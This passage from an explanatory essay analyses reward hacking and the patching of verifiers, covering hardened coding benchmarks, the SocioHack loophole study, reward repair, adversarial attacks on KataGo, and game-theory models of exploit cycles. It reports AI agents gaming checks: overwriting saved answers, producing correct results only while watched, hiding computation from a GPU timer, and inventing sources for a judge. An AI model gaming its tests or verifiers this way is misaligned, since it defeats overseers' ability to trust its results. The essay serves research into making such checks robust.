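Some repairs also rejected honest solutions. On the 77 Terminal Bench tasks that Zhong and colleagues hardened, the pass rate for honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, which requires debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a test that compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. The test stopped agents from faking a successful result, but it also failed honest solutions that legitimately changed the calculation.

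The stricter checks in the later study reduced this loss. Over 15 rounds on Terminal Bench, Opus 5's honest pass rate fell by about two percentage points, and Sol's rose by two. Honest pass rates fell more on the 155 automatically generated SETA tasks, from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5 and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Zeng and colleagues tested the value of the checks by removing them. Honest solutions by Opus 5 then passed only 71.2% of the time, a drop of 20 points that came mostly in the first two rounds. Attacks also became slightly less successful, at 57.5% instead of 63.1% for an attacker with the verifier's code. For training, less than 6 points of extra protection does not justify the loss in honest success.

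Testing a repair against known honest solutions can't catch every mistake. In a task to build an image classifier, one repair accepted all 11 honest solutions on file. A new solver then organized its program differently and failed because the repair had stopped copying one of the program's files to the verifier. In its next attempt, the fixer restored the copying step and kept the new defence.

### What zero successes in three attempts can show

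Across the three benchmarks in the later study, Opus 5 could initially exploit 295 tasks unaided. After hardening, it failed in all three of its attempts on 201 of them (68%). Three failures are weak evidence that a particular task can't be exploited. An attacker that finds an exploit on 5% of attempts would miss it three times in a row 86% of the time. A policy with the same chance per attempt that practised the task 80 times would find the exploit at least once 98% of the time.

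The pattern across tasks is a little more reassuring. On Terminal Bench, 12.1% of Opus 5's unaided attacks succeeded. If every task had been equally vulnerable, about 32% of tasks would have been exploited at least once in three attempts, but only 17.6% were. About two thirds of the attacks on those 18 or so tasks succeeded. The remaining flaws therefore seem concentrated in a minority of tasks, and many of the others may be fairly secure against this attacker. Developers could drop the vulnerable tasks or work on them further.

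The success rates of 12.1% for attacks and 91.2% for honest work are also not the payoffs in the worked example, so they don't show whether cheating still earns more reward than honest work. Each attacker starts afresh and often fails because it finds no exploit. A policy in training can repeat what worked, so an exploit that is hard to find may earn full reward nearly every time once the policy has learned it. The more relevant measure is the difference in reward between the exploit and an honest answer. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) measures this for verifiers whose rules are in plain language, and found that repeated rewriting cut the exploit's average lead from 0.43 to 0.01.

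Unlike the unaided attackers, a policy in training also learns whether its programs passed. Zhong and colleagues collected their KernelBench attacks once and scored the same programs against each version of the verifier, which is reasonable for attackers without that feedback. A policy in training can use the feedback to adapt to each patch, so it falls somewhere between an unaided attacker and one that can read the code.

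A KernelBench task in the later study shows how a loop can stop too soon. The hacker overwrote the saved correct answers, then read them, and then altered the reference program. After three repairs, it returned correct results only while the verifier was checking them, and after a fourth, it computed one correct result and reused it. The fixer responded by changing the input each time. The hacker's next three attacks failed, and the loop labelled the task robust. Opus 5 then found another exploit that did the real work on the CPU, where the verifier's GPU timer didn't count it.

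Neither group trained a policy on the hardened tasks. Zeng and colleagues suggest running the loop during training, so that the hacker and the repairs improve along with the policy.

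## Whether a patch removes the flaw or only the form it took

A patch can close one instance of an exploit or remove the mechanism behind all its instances. In the SETA task about worker processes, the first three repairs each closed one instance, and the fourth removed the mechanism.

### Adding rules to a score that stays the same

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* trains a policy against a growing list of patches to written regulations. The researchers built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 come from real regulations whose loopholes regulators later closed, with the historical amendments removed and kept as an answer key. The other 40 consist of 20 invented systems with planted loopholes and 20 fictional rewrites of those invented systems.

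The policy is a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. It reads a regulation, the scoring rules and the patches so far, then writes a plan. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, acts as the simulator. It matches the plan to a fixed list of actions, works out the consequences from a hidden description and computes a score. The prompt doesn't mention loopholes. After each iteration of six plans, Gemini writes a new rule against every successful exploit, and any later plan that breaks a rule gets no reward. The simulator and its scoring never change, so the patches only add prohibitions, and the score still rewards the same outcomes.

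After ten iterations, the policy's strategies matched 61.25% of the historical amendments on average, compared with 53.75% for the same number of plans sampled from the untrained model without patches. The first strategy found in each environment already matched 44.37% on average, because one plan can combine many loopholes. In the airline-ticket environment, a single plan matched nine of the ten amendments. On the fictional systems, the trained policy did worse than one-pass sampling (52.1% against 60.6%).

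The researchers also multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by factors from 0 to 20. In a social media environment, an account suspension normally deducts 100 points, so at the top setting it deducted 2,000. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed the share of historical loopholes found. A penalty can discourage an exploit only if the exploit sometimes triggers it, so a plan that never causes a suspension loses no points however large the penalty is. The researchers measured whether the policy ever found a loophole, so a penalty could make the policy use a loophole much less often without changing that measure.

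### More loopholes, lower scores

The paper concludes that patching and loophole discovery do not settle into a stable state. Its main evidence comes from extending training from 10 iterations to 100 in five historical environments.

| Environment | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Best score | Iteration of best score | Plans passing in last iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 72,000 | 50 | 0% |
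| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 355 | 0 | 17% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 4,425 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 13,150 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 328 | 1 | 0% |

The number of loopholes kept growing through all 100 iterations, which supports the paper's conclusion, but the scores are mostly evidence against it. Three of the five runs reached their best score by iteration 12, and in the airline run no later plan beat the best one from the start of training. What the policy found later often scored low, so in the terms of the worked example, displacement continued but earned less reward.

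The last column also suggests that the loopholes were running out rather than endlessly being replaced by new ones. A plan seems to pass if it obeys every rule and so can earn reward. Passing can't mean setting a new record, because one in six of the final airline plans passed and that run's record dates from the start. In the other four runs, none of the final plans passed, so the policy was earning nothing from loopholes by then. But six plans are a small sample, and the patches may have blocked legitimate plans too. The study doesn't give scores for legitimate plans, so we can't tell when loopholes stopped earning more reward than following the rules as intended.

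The procurement run had its best score halfway through, so regulators who stopped at iteration 40 would have underestimated what was left.

SocioHack's reward calculation also keeps the search going. A plan that obeys the rules earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 for its rank among the plans in its group. If the record is 4,000 points, the best plan in a group earns about 1.5 whether it scores 10 points or 3,900. Even a nearly worthless loophole therefore gets strong reinforcement if the other plans in its group are worse.

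The count may also exaggerate how varied the loopholes were. In the ten-iteration runs on historical environments, about 91% of the strategies matched an amendment that regulators had actually made. The airline environment has ten such amendments, and the long run matched seven of them. If a similar share of strategies matched in that run, most of its 65 loopholes were variations on about seven underlying gaps.

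### What the patches left in place

The researchers attribute the continued exploits to the patches, many of which described what an exploit looked like but did not change the mechanism that earned reward. Later plans therefore complied with the wording and still used the same mechanism.

The drug-patent environment shows how a patch can remove only the form a flaw took. In the United States, a brand-name manufacturer that sues a generic competitor over a patent can delay the competitor's approval by 30 months, and companies used to obtain several such delays in a row. The policy first exploited these repeated delays, and the resulting patch allowed only one per application, as a 2003 reform by Congress did. The next patches restricted payments to competitors for staying off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches limited the extra protection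 a company can get by reformulating a drug, and Congress has debated similar limits without passing them. Each patch closed one way of gaining more time without a competitor. Real lawmakers have followed much the same sequence for over twenty years, so narrow patches aren't peculiar to language models. The researchers caution that the order won't always match.

SocioHack can't show what better patches would have done. The same Gemini model ran the simulator, wrote the patches and judged which loopholes matched which amendments, so a habit of writing narrow patches would affect every result. The judging seems sound, since Gemini's judgments matched those of human annotators on 93 of 100 pairs. The simulator's reading of the plans is less certain, since both annotators accepted only 74% of the readings that recorded any actions. The policy model was barely better than chance (53.7%) at guessing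 which of two plans the simulator would score higher, so it probably wasn't just exploiting the simulator's quirks.

The paper's most important limitation is that its scoring was held fixed. According to the paper, exploitation persists unless a patch repairs the reward function. The finding therefore applies to lists of prohibitions, like the penalties in Arbital's heroin story, but can't show what happens when designers repair the reward.

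### Correcting the reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tests that kind of repair in four simulations, none with a language model. Its method, PBRR, adds a learned correction to the designers' faulty reward. In each round, a policy trains on the current reward, and a labeller compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. A neural network then learns a correction that makes the total reward agree with those comparisons. The training discourages changes where the original reward already ranked a pair correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, it favours lowering the reward for the worse behaviour over raising the reward for the better one.

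In one simulation, an agent waters tomatoes, but all the tomatoes look watered whenever it stands at a sprinkler. The agent can reach the sprinkler by many routes, and a rule against each route would be a patch of the SocioHack kind. Lowering the reward for being at the sprinkler removes the incentive to take any of them.

In all four simulations, the repaired reward produced a policy that did better than the reference policy on a true reward hidden from the learner. But a repair can stop too early. The paper gives a small example, shown here with invented numbers, in which a policy chooses among four plans and the reference policy always chooses L.

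| Plan | Original reward | Reward after one correction | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| L (reference) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| M | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| N | 4 | 4 | 9 |

The policy first chooses K. The labeller prefers L to K, so the correction lowers K's reward below L's, and the policy moves to M. The labeller prefers M to L, and the reward already ranks them that way, so the corrections stop. The exploit is gone and the policy beats the reference, so someone watching only for exploits would call this a success, even though the policy never tries N, the best plan by far.

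To test whether the repairs held for new policies, the researchers trained policies from scratch on the repaired rewards in three of the simulations: traffic control, pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing for diabetes. In all three, the new policies did nearly as well as possible when training lasted as long as it had during the repair. With longer training, the traffic and pandemic policies did as well or better, but the insulin policies deteriorated.

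The original reward in the insulin simulation gave too much weight to the cost of treatment and too little to the patient's health. The correction was based on how policies behaved after a certain amount of training. Longer training may have taken the new policies into situations that no labeller had compared, where the old preference for cheap treatment still applied. The study doesn't establish this, but it recommends training the final policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. The repair therefore worked only for a given amount of optimization pressure.

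These results also make the method look somewhat better than it is. The comparisons were generated by a formula based on the true reward, with some random noise. When the researchers doubled the noise in the tomato simulation, so that a pair labelled correctly 90% of the time was now labelled correctly only 75% of the time, the repair worked less well. The method also failed there when it started from a random reward. It needs a proxy that is already partly right, though most proxies people write are.

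### Patching a Go program against trained opponents

Go programs have a longer history of patching than any of these simulations. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, chooses moves with a neural network and search. It plays at a superhuman level when it examines about 64 positions (called visits) per move. Researchers showed in 2022 that it could still lose to an adversary, a second program trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo.

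One early adversary exploited the way KataGo passed its turn. The researchers stopped this with a fixed rule, described on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that forbids KataGo from passing while it has legal moves outside its own territory. The rule removed the mechanism, because every version of the exploit needed an early pass. A new adversary then beat the patched program with a different exploit, the cyclic attack, which gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring while KataGo still evaluates it as safe.

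No simple rule lets a program detect when such a ring is in danger, so KataGo's developer patched this weakness with examples. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play training games started from cyclic positions. Playing without search, a network released in May 2023 beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Retrained adversaries still beat it and its successors. The developer added positions from two of these new attacks in February 2024, but another cyclic adversary beat the May 2024 network.

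In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues patched the undefended 2022 network more thoroughly. In each of nine rounds, they retrained KataGo until its win rate levelled off, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then retrained the adversary against the improved program until it won most games or used up its computing budget. Finally, they trained new adversaries that had played no part in those rounds.

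| Program | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 network | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 network | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 network | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
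| After nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

With a modest amount of search, each retrained program usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. Old exploits didn't return, probably because the training data still included games from every previous round. But each new adversary found another cyclic position that the program misjudged. A great many such positions exist, differing in the size of the ring, the stones inside it and the groups around it, and an adversary needs only one. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the robustness did not transfer to unseen adversaries.

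KataGo was trained on nine rounds of examples of the cyclic attack and still failed on new variations. Human amateurs can learn to recognize the attack and defend against it, and the variations make little difference to them. This is evidence against the idea that varied patches will teach a general rule.

The rounds of patching did make attacks harder. The original adversary won 97% of its games against an undefended program at 4,096 visits, while the fresh adversary's win rate against the final program levelled off at 4% after about 1,400 GPU-days of computing. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and that finding the attacks took 18 times as much. They therefore suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually give a full defence.

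Some rounds also gave a false impression of progress. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did fairly badly against the programs they trained against, so someone who stopped after round eight might have thought the weakness was nearly gone. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat all the earlier programs. The researchers concluded that the weaker adversaries had got stuck during training and that the programs they faced were no more robust than the last one.

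It is hard to replace the mechanism behind a flaw when nobody knows what it is. One theory was that the flaw came from KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board in local patches and might lose track of a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong program using a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained cyclic adversary still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They now suspect self-play training, since a program that plays only against itself rarely sees these positions.

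The peer-reviewed version, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2025), also concludes that none of the defences withstands an adversary trained against it. No later work seems to have reported a Go program that does.

### An opponent's attack and a reward exploit

A defence that fails in Go may be good enough for a training environment, at least where the tasks are within the policy's reach, because a policy in training can usually earn reward by doing the task. A Go adversary has no such alternative. The original cyclic adversary plays so badly that amateurs can beat it, and it wins only by provoking KataGo's mistake, so even an attack that works 4% of the time might be its best option. In the worked example, an exploit that succeeded 42% of the time would earn less than honest programming on ordinary tasks, where honest work earns 0.70, but more on the harder task, where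 honest work earns 0.30.

The Go adversary also has better information than a policy in training. It can run KataGo's network on any position to find out how the program would respond, whereas the policy normally receives only its scores.

In one respect, though, defending a Go program is easier than patching reward exploits. The rules of Go determine who won, so every successful attack shows up as a loss, and the defender can train on it with the correct label. With reward exploits, someone has to notice the cheating first. Tseng and colleagues could see every successful attack, and their nine rounds still weren't enough.

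The comparison with KataGo is closest when the verifier is itself a neural network, such as a reward model or a model judge. Designers can't forbid it from misjudging persuasive answers the way the Go researchers forbade KataGo from passing. They can train it on examples of its mistakes, as KataGo's developer did, or limit what the policy can show the verifier.

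## Game models in which patches accumulate

Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo on games from every earlier round, so old attacks stopped working, but each new adversary found another attack that worked. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, gives conditions under which a process like this has to end.

### The designer and the policy as players

In the simplest model, a designer picks a reward and a policy picks the behaviour that scores best against it. That behaviour is a best response, meaning a strategy with the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that best response is the same operation as greedy policy improvement in reinforcement learning, where a policy switches to whichever action currently looks most valuable. Training against a fixed reward is therefore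 an approximate search for a best response.

Two strategies form an equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses.

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. Models of reward design often make the designer the leader because a policy can't train on a reward that doesn't exist yet, though some models of repeated retraining make the policy the leader. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, compare the designer to a teacher who announces a grading scheme. If only the final exam counts, students may skip their homework and cram the night before, so the teacher should predict how students will behave under a scheme before choosing it.

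### Keeping every patch

Suppose a policy can cheat on coding tasks by copying answers from the test files, the project's history or the web. Without checks, these exploits succeed 60%, 90% and 30% of the time (invented figures). The designer can run only one check per attempt, and each check always stops the exploit it looks for.

| Check | Copy from tests | Copy from history | Copy from web |
|---|---|---|---|
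| Tests | 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| History | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Web | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 |

The policy maximizes the same number that the designer minimizes, so the game is zero-sum. The designer's best single check is the history check, which holds the policy to 0.60. The designer can do better with a mixed strategy, choosing a check at random for each attempt with fixed probabilities.

The double oracle method finds the right probabilities without examining the whole table at once. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, devised it for a robot that must cross a building while an opponent places sensors to watch it. Each player keeps a list of strategies that starts with one entry, and each round has three steps.

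1. Solve the small game in which both players may use only the strategies on their lists.
2. Find each player's best response to the other's solution, this time from all possible strategies.
3. Add these responses to the lists, or stop if both are already there.

Suppose the designer's list starts with the tests check and the policy's list starts with copying from tests. The policy earns nothing, and its best response is to copy from history, which earns 0.90. In the second round, the designer adds the history check.

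In the third round, the designer runs the tests check with probability *x* and the history check otherwise. Copying from tests then earns 0.6(1 − *x*) and copying from history earns 0.9*x*. The designer does best by setting *x* = 0.4, where both earn 0.36. The policy copies from tests 60% of the time and from history 40%, which earns 0.36 under either check. Copying from the web would earn only 0.30 against the designer's mixture, and running the web check would let the policy earn 0.72. Neither player would gain by adding another strategy, so the method stops.

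The double oracle algorithm always stops if the number of strategies is finite, because every round before the last adds at least one strategy to a player's list. When it stops, neither player can improve by using any strategy in the full game, so the result is an equilibrium. In the worst case, the lists contain every strategy by then. They were much shorter in McMahan and colleagues' tests, where one problem with 328 possible sensor placements took 47 rounds.

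Exploits can remain at equilibrium. The policy still earns 0.36 by cheating, and further rounds of checks by the designer will not change that. On a hard task where honest work earns only 0.30, the policy will keep cheating.

In this example, cheating persists because the designer cannot run all three checks on every attempt. A designer who did so could hold every exploit to zero. Developers can often combine repairs to verifier code in this way, as with the shared defences on KernelBench, though combined repairs can also reject honest solutions.

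### Answering only the latest exploit

A designer who discards the old patch whenever they add a new one may never reach an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if each player always counters the other's last move, play cycles through rock, paper and scissors forever.

A model judge can produce the same cycle. Suppose the designer has three prompts for the judge, and the table gives the reward for each kind of bad answer.

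| Prompt | Padded answer | Bare confident claim | Invented sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize padding | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Demand sources | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Distrust sources | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The policy pads its answers, so the designer penalizes padding. The policy switches to unsupported claims, the designer requires sources, and the policy invents them. When the designer tells the judge to distrust sources, padding increases the reward again. Each patch works against the exploit that prompted it, so someone who saw only three rounds would count three successful patches.

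*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) gives the general reason. Players who respond only to each other's latest move use one strategy at a time, so they can't settle if the game has no equilibrium in which each player uses a single strategy. Both games above have only mixed equilibria. In the judge game, the equilibrium is to use each prompt a third of the time, which holds every exploit to 0.5. Requiring approval under all three prompts would stop all three exploits, but it would probably also reject every honest answer, since an answer either cites sources or doesn't.

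A reward model that developers refit only on recent outputs can fall into this kind of cycle. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps old patches by fitting each correction to all the comparisons collected so far. The paper also analyzes a version with extra exploration, assuming that an attempt's true reward is a linear function of known features. It proves that the total shortfall from the best policy then grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. This result relies on the fixed set of features, much as convergence in the double oracle method relies on a finite list of strategies.

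The version the researchers tested lacks the extra exploration, so the guarantee does not cover it. It was still more stable than the other methods in three of the four simulations. The other methods' performance fluctuated or declined as they collected more comparisons, because a small change in the reward could greatly change the policy's behaviour.

### How long the list can get

The double oracle method is guaranteed to stop, but it may take a very large number of rounds. Zhang and Sandholm describe a game in which one player picks a string of *k* binary digits and the other tries to guess it. An exact equilibrium requires all 2ᵏ strings, which is more than a million when *k* is 20. The players get close to equilibrium much sooner, and after 200 rounds neither can gain more than about 0.02 by changing strategy, when payoffs range from −1 to 1. But if the string is an exploit and the guess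 is a patch that stops only that exploit, patching would appear to have settled down while the policy still cheated successfully nearly every time.

In another of their games, two players each name a whole number below *n*. The player with the larger number wins one point, or two points if it is larger by exactly one. Suppose the policy's number measures how elaborate its exploit is, and the designer's number measures how elaborate an exploit the verifier can handle. If both players' lists go up to 5, both choose 5, and the best response is 6. The highest number rises by one each round until it reaches *n* − 1. With a million numbers and random starting points, this takes hundreds of thousands of rounds on average.

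The game ends in a draw, but until then every patch would be followed by a slightly more elaborate exploit, as in the argument for endless displacement. If there were no largest number, the game would have no equilibrium, since a larger number could beat any choice. A policy that grows more capable during training resembles this second case because it keeps gaining new strategies.

Both games are deliberately difficult. Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice the method tends to reach strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games too large to list. The nine rounds of KataGo training are consistent with either a long game that eventually ends or one that never does.

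### Effort that moves to what the reward measures

The games so far treat exploits as separate options. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) instead uses an economic model of employees who neglect whatever their bonus doesn't measure. A policy divides a fixed amount of effort among N qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and the reward measures only K of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how far the policy follows the reward instead of the designer's priorities. Wang and Huang prove that the policy puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities whenever K is less than N and λ is above zero.

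Each patch in this model measures one more quality. Suppose there are five equally important qualities, the value of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and λ is 0.5. If the reward weights the measured qualities correctly, the policy spends a quarter as much effort on each unmeasured quality as on each measured one, whereas the ideal is to spend 20% of the effort on each of the five.

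| Qualities measured | Effort on each unmeasured quality | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| 5 | None left | 0% |

Every patch displaces effort from the qualities still unmeasured, and the second patch makes the overall result slightly worse. The loss then shrinks with further patches and vanishes when the reward covers every quality. Patching can therefore converge even though each patch displaces effort, provided that the list of qualities is finite and designers can measure them all.

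Wang and Huang doubt that they can, at least for agents with many tools. Each tool and each pair of tools can be used well or badly, so ten tools give up to 55 qualities to check and twenty give up to 210. A budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools therefore covers a shrinking share of the qualities. They conclude that reward hacking grows "structurally and without bound", but this doesn't follow from the shrinking share alone. In the example above, measuring one quality out of fifty loses only 0.9% of the value, less than measuring one out of five, because a single measured quality can draw only a limited amount of effort from the rest. The loss would grow if training also put much more weight on the measured quality.

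### Changing an incomplete reward over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a designer who can never measure everything at once. One example is a system that recommends content. People care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total worth is their sum. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The proxy reward counts only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values, optimization could go as follows.

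| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy reward | Total worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Limit | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy reward rises throughout, but the total worth rises at first and then falls below its starting value. The loss stops at 14.1 only because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an unmeasured attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually pushes the total worth below any given level.

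The theorem assumes that people want more of every attribute, that the proxy increases with each attribute it includes, and that the system eventually maximizes the proxy. It also assumes that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. This usually holds when each attribute has diminishing returns, so that further gains in revenue are worth less and are harder to get. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the model among works that discuss limiting how strongly a system optimizes, and stopping midway would indeed have been best in the table.

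Letting the designer update the proxy doesn't help by itself. In the worst case, the system gains a tiny amount of revenue by destroying a huge amount of diversity before the designer can react, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Updating helps if the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces an unmeasured attribute only when this increases a measured one.

The designer then rewards whichever attributes currently matter most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this by sensitivity, the worth an attribute adds per unit of the limited resource. In the example, an attribute with value *s* has sensitivity 1/(2*s*), so the attributes with the lowest values matter most. These are revenue and engagement at the start, and diversity and well-being when the values are 7, 7, 1 and 1. If the designer switches the proxy accordingly, and the system changes the world only a little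 between updates, every step increases the total worth.

With a two-attribute proxy, this guarantee ends when the three scarcest attributes are equal. Values of 4, 4, 4 and 7.2 are worth 19.2, below the maximum of 20. To reach the best state, the system must also hold all the unmeasured attributes constant. The designer then rewards the most and least sensitive attributes together, so that the system trades one against the other, and repeats this with each new pair. The proof also requires that worth have no increasing returns and that the resource limit be convex.

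The guarantee requires frequent updates. Suppose instead that the designer rewards revenue and engagement until the system has fully optimized them, then does the same with diversity and well-being, and so on. The values alternate between 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 7.1, 7.1, and the total worth is 14.1 each time. Slow patches therefore produce the same cycling as in rock-paper-scissors. A developer who trains a policy to its limit on each new reward is closer to this case than to the one with the guarantee.

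The designer must also know the current sensitivities, which amounts to knowing what the proxy leaves out. An unnoticed exploit violates that assumption, as it does for the halving bound.

### Policies that don't respond perfectly

The designer's plan as leader depends on predicting the follower, and real policies are not exact maximizers. Wu and colleagues identify three ways the prediction can fail. The follower may have several equally good responses and choose the one that is worst for the designer, the designer may misjudge the follower's rewards, or the follower may choose a response slightly worse than its best.

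The last problem gives another reason for a low, steady rate of exploitation. Wu and colleagues use a standard model in which the chance of choosing an option falls exponentially as its payoff drops. Suppose a lead of 0.05 makes an option about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. If honest work earns 0.70 and the best open exploit 0.55, as after the third patch in the worked example, the policy will still cheat about 5% of the time. Doubling the lead to 0.30 cuts this to about 0.25%. A designer should therefore keep patching until honest work leads by a comfortable margin, rather than stopping as soon as it is ahead.

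Wu and colleagues' method finds rewards with such a margin when the designer has a fixed budget of extra reward to distribute. A solution exists if the designer could get the best result without using the whole budget, assuming that the follower breaks ties in the designer's favour. Wu and colleagues tested the method on problems such as network defence, where a defender uses decoys to draw an attacker away from real targets, and it was more robust than the standard solution in every case. The method needs a complete model of the follower's options, which designers rarely have for a language model.

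Language models also respond imperfectly to rewards because training usually penalizes them for moving far from their starting behaviour. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best reward for the designer to set may therefore differ from the user's own values. In its example, a model initially gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these answers at 1 and 2. If the designer uses those values as rewards, the trained model gives the neutral answer 23% of the time. With rewards of 0 and 3, it does so 69% of the time.

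They also cap the reward, because a very large one would push the model far from its starting behaviour and make reward hacking more likely. The best capped reward gives the maximum to every answer above a certain quality and nothing to the rest. The calculation assumes that the designer's estimate of the user's preferences is correct, so if that estimate overrates an exploit, exaggerating the reward will make the exploit more attractive too.

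## Game models in which the reward model is retrained

Developers usually patch a reward model by collecting fresh judgements of the policy's latest outputs and refitting the model to them, a process they often call iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They seldom write a rule against an exploit.

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of many prompts.
2. People, or a model standing in for them, choose the better answer in each pair.
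3. The developers refit the reward model to these choices.
4. They train the policy against the new reward model, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting behaviour, and return to step 1.

Most reward models convert the difference between two scores into a probability. A lead of 1 means the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Suppose the model scores a padded answer 2 and a plain one 1, but 80% of people prefer the plain one. Refitting shifts the scores until the plain answer leads by about 1.4, which corresponds to 80%, and this reduces the policy's incentive to pad. But the refit also shifts the scores of answers that nobody judged, and the policy's response determines which answers people judge next, and so the data used for the next patch.

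### When refitting settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied this kind of feedback in general in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower will default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a model stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use produces the same model.

Whether repeated refitting reaches a stable model depends on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The second quantity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss (the error that fitting minimizes) in any direction. When γ is large, the loss is shaped like a steep bowl, and a shift in the data barely moves its lowest point. The smoothness, β, is the most that the slope of the loss can change for each unit of shift in the data.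 Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε is less than γ/β, refitting converges to a single stable model, and each refit multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

For example, suppose a reward model has one parameter, θ, its penalty on padding. A heavier penalty makes the policy pad less, so the penalty that best fits the next judgements is lighter, say 1 − εθ. The arithmetic follows an example in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), with the direction of the feedback reversed. Both β and γ are 1, so the limit on ε is 1.

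| Refit | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 1.5, all data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0 | −1.63 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1 | 3.44 | 0.40 |
| Stable penalty | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When ε is 0.5, each refit halves the distance between the penalty and its stable value. When ε is 1, the penalty switches on and off forever, and padding returns every second round. When ε is 1.5, the swings grow, and in some rounds the penalty is negative, so the reward model rewards padding.

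In the last column, the developers refit on every batch collected so far. Each new batch is a smaller share of the data, so it moves the penalty less, and the refits settle even though ε is above the limit. This works because a heavier penalty produces data that lead the next refit to a lighter one. If a heavier penalty led to an even heavier one, keeping old data would only slow the drift.

Developers could also raise γ by adding a regularization term that discourages large parameters. Doubling γ makes the third case settle, but at a penalty of 0.29 instead of 0.40, so the reward model would penalize padding too little.

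The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that repeated refitting is not guaranteed to converge if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) cites examples in which refitting diverges once εβ/γ exceeds 1.

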